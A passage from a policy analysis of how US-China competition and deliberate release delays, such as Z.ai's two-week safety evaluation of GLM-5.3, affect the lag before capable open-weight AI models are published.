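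A longer lag might also ease competition from Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. It wants these models to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and it thinks the range between the two is narrow. Weaker Chinese competition would widen that range. An American company could then attract users with an older model whose risks it understood better, and keep its newest one closed.

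But weaker Chinese competition would also make it easier for an American company to take the lead in open models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) presents open weights as a way to extend American technological leadership. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that American laboratories should publish open models more aggressively because abandoning this market would be very risky. An American company that sells chips or cloud services might see a Chinese slowdown as a chance to take the lead, and its release would end every other developer's delay just as a Chinese release would.

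Chinese developers can also lengthen the lag by delaying their own releases. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is very little time to repair software, but the delay would add two weeks to L for every Western developer holding back a comparable model. If Chinese developers waited three months before publishing, the lag would grow by about as much as the earlier formula predicts from a doubling of the compute ratio.
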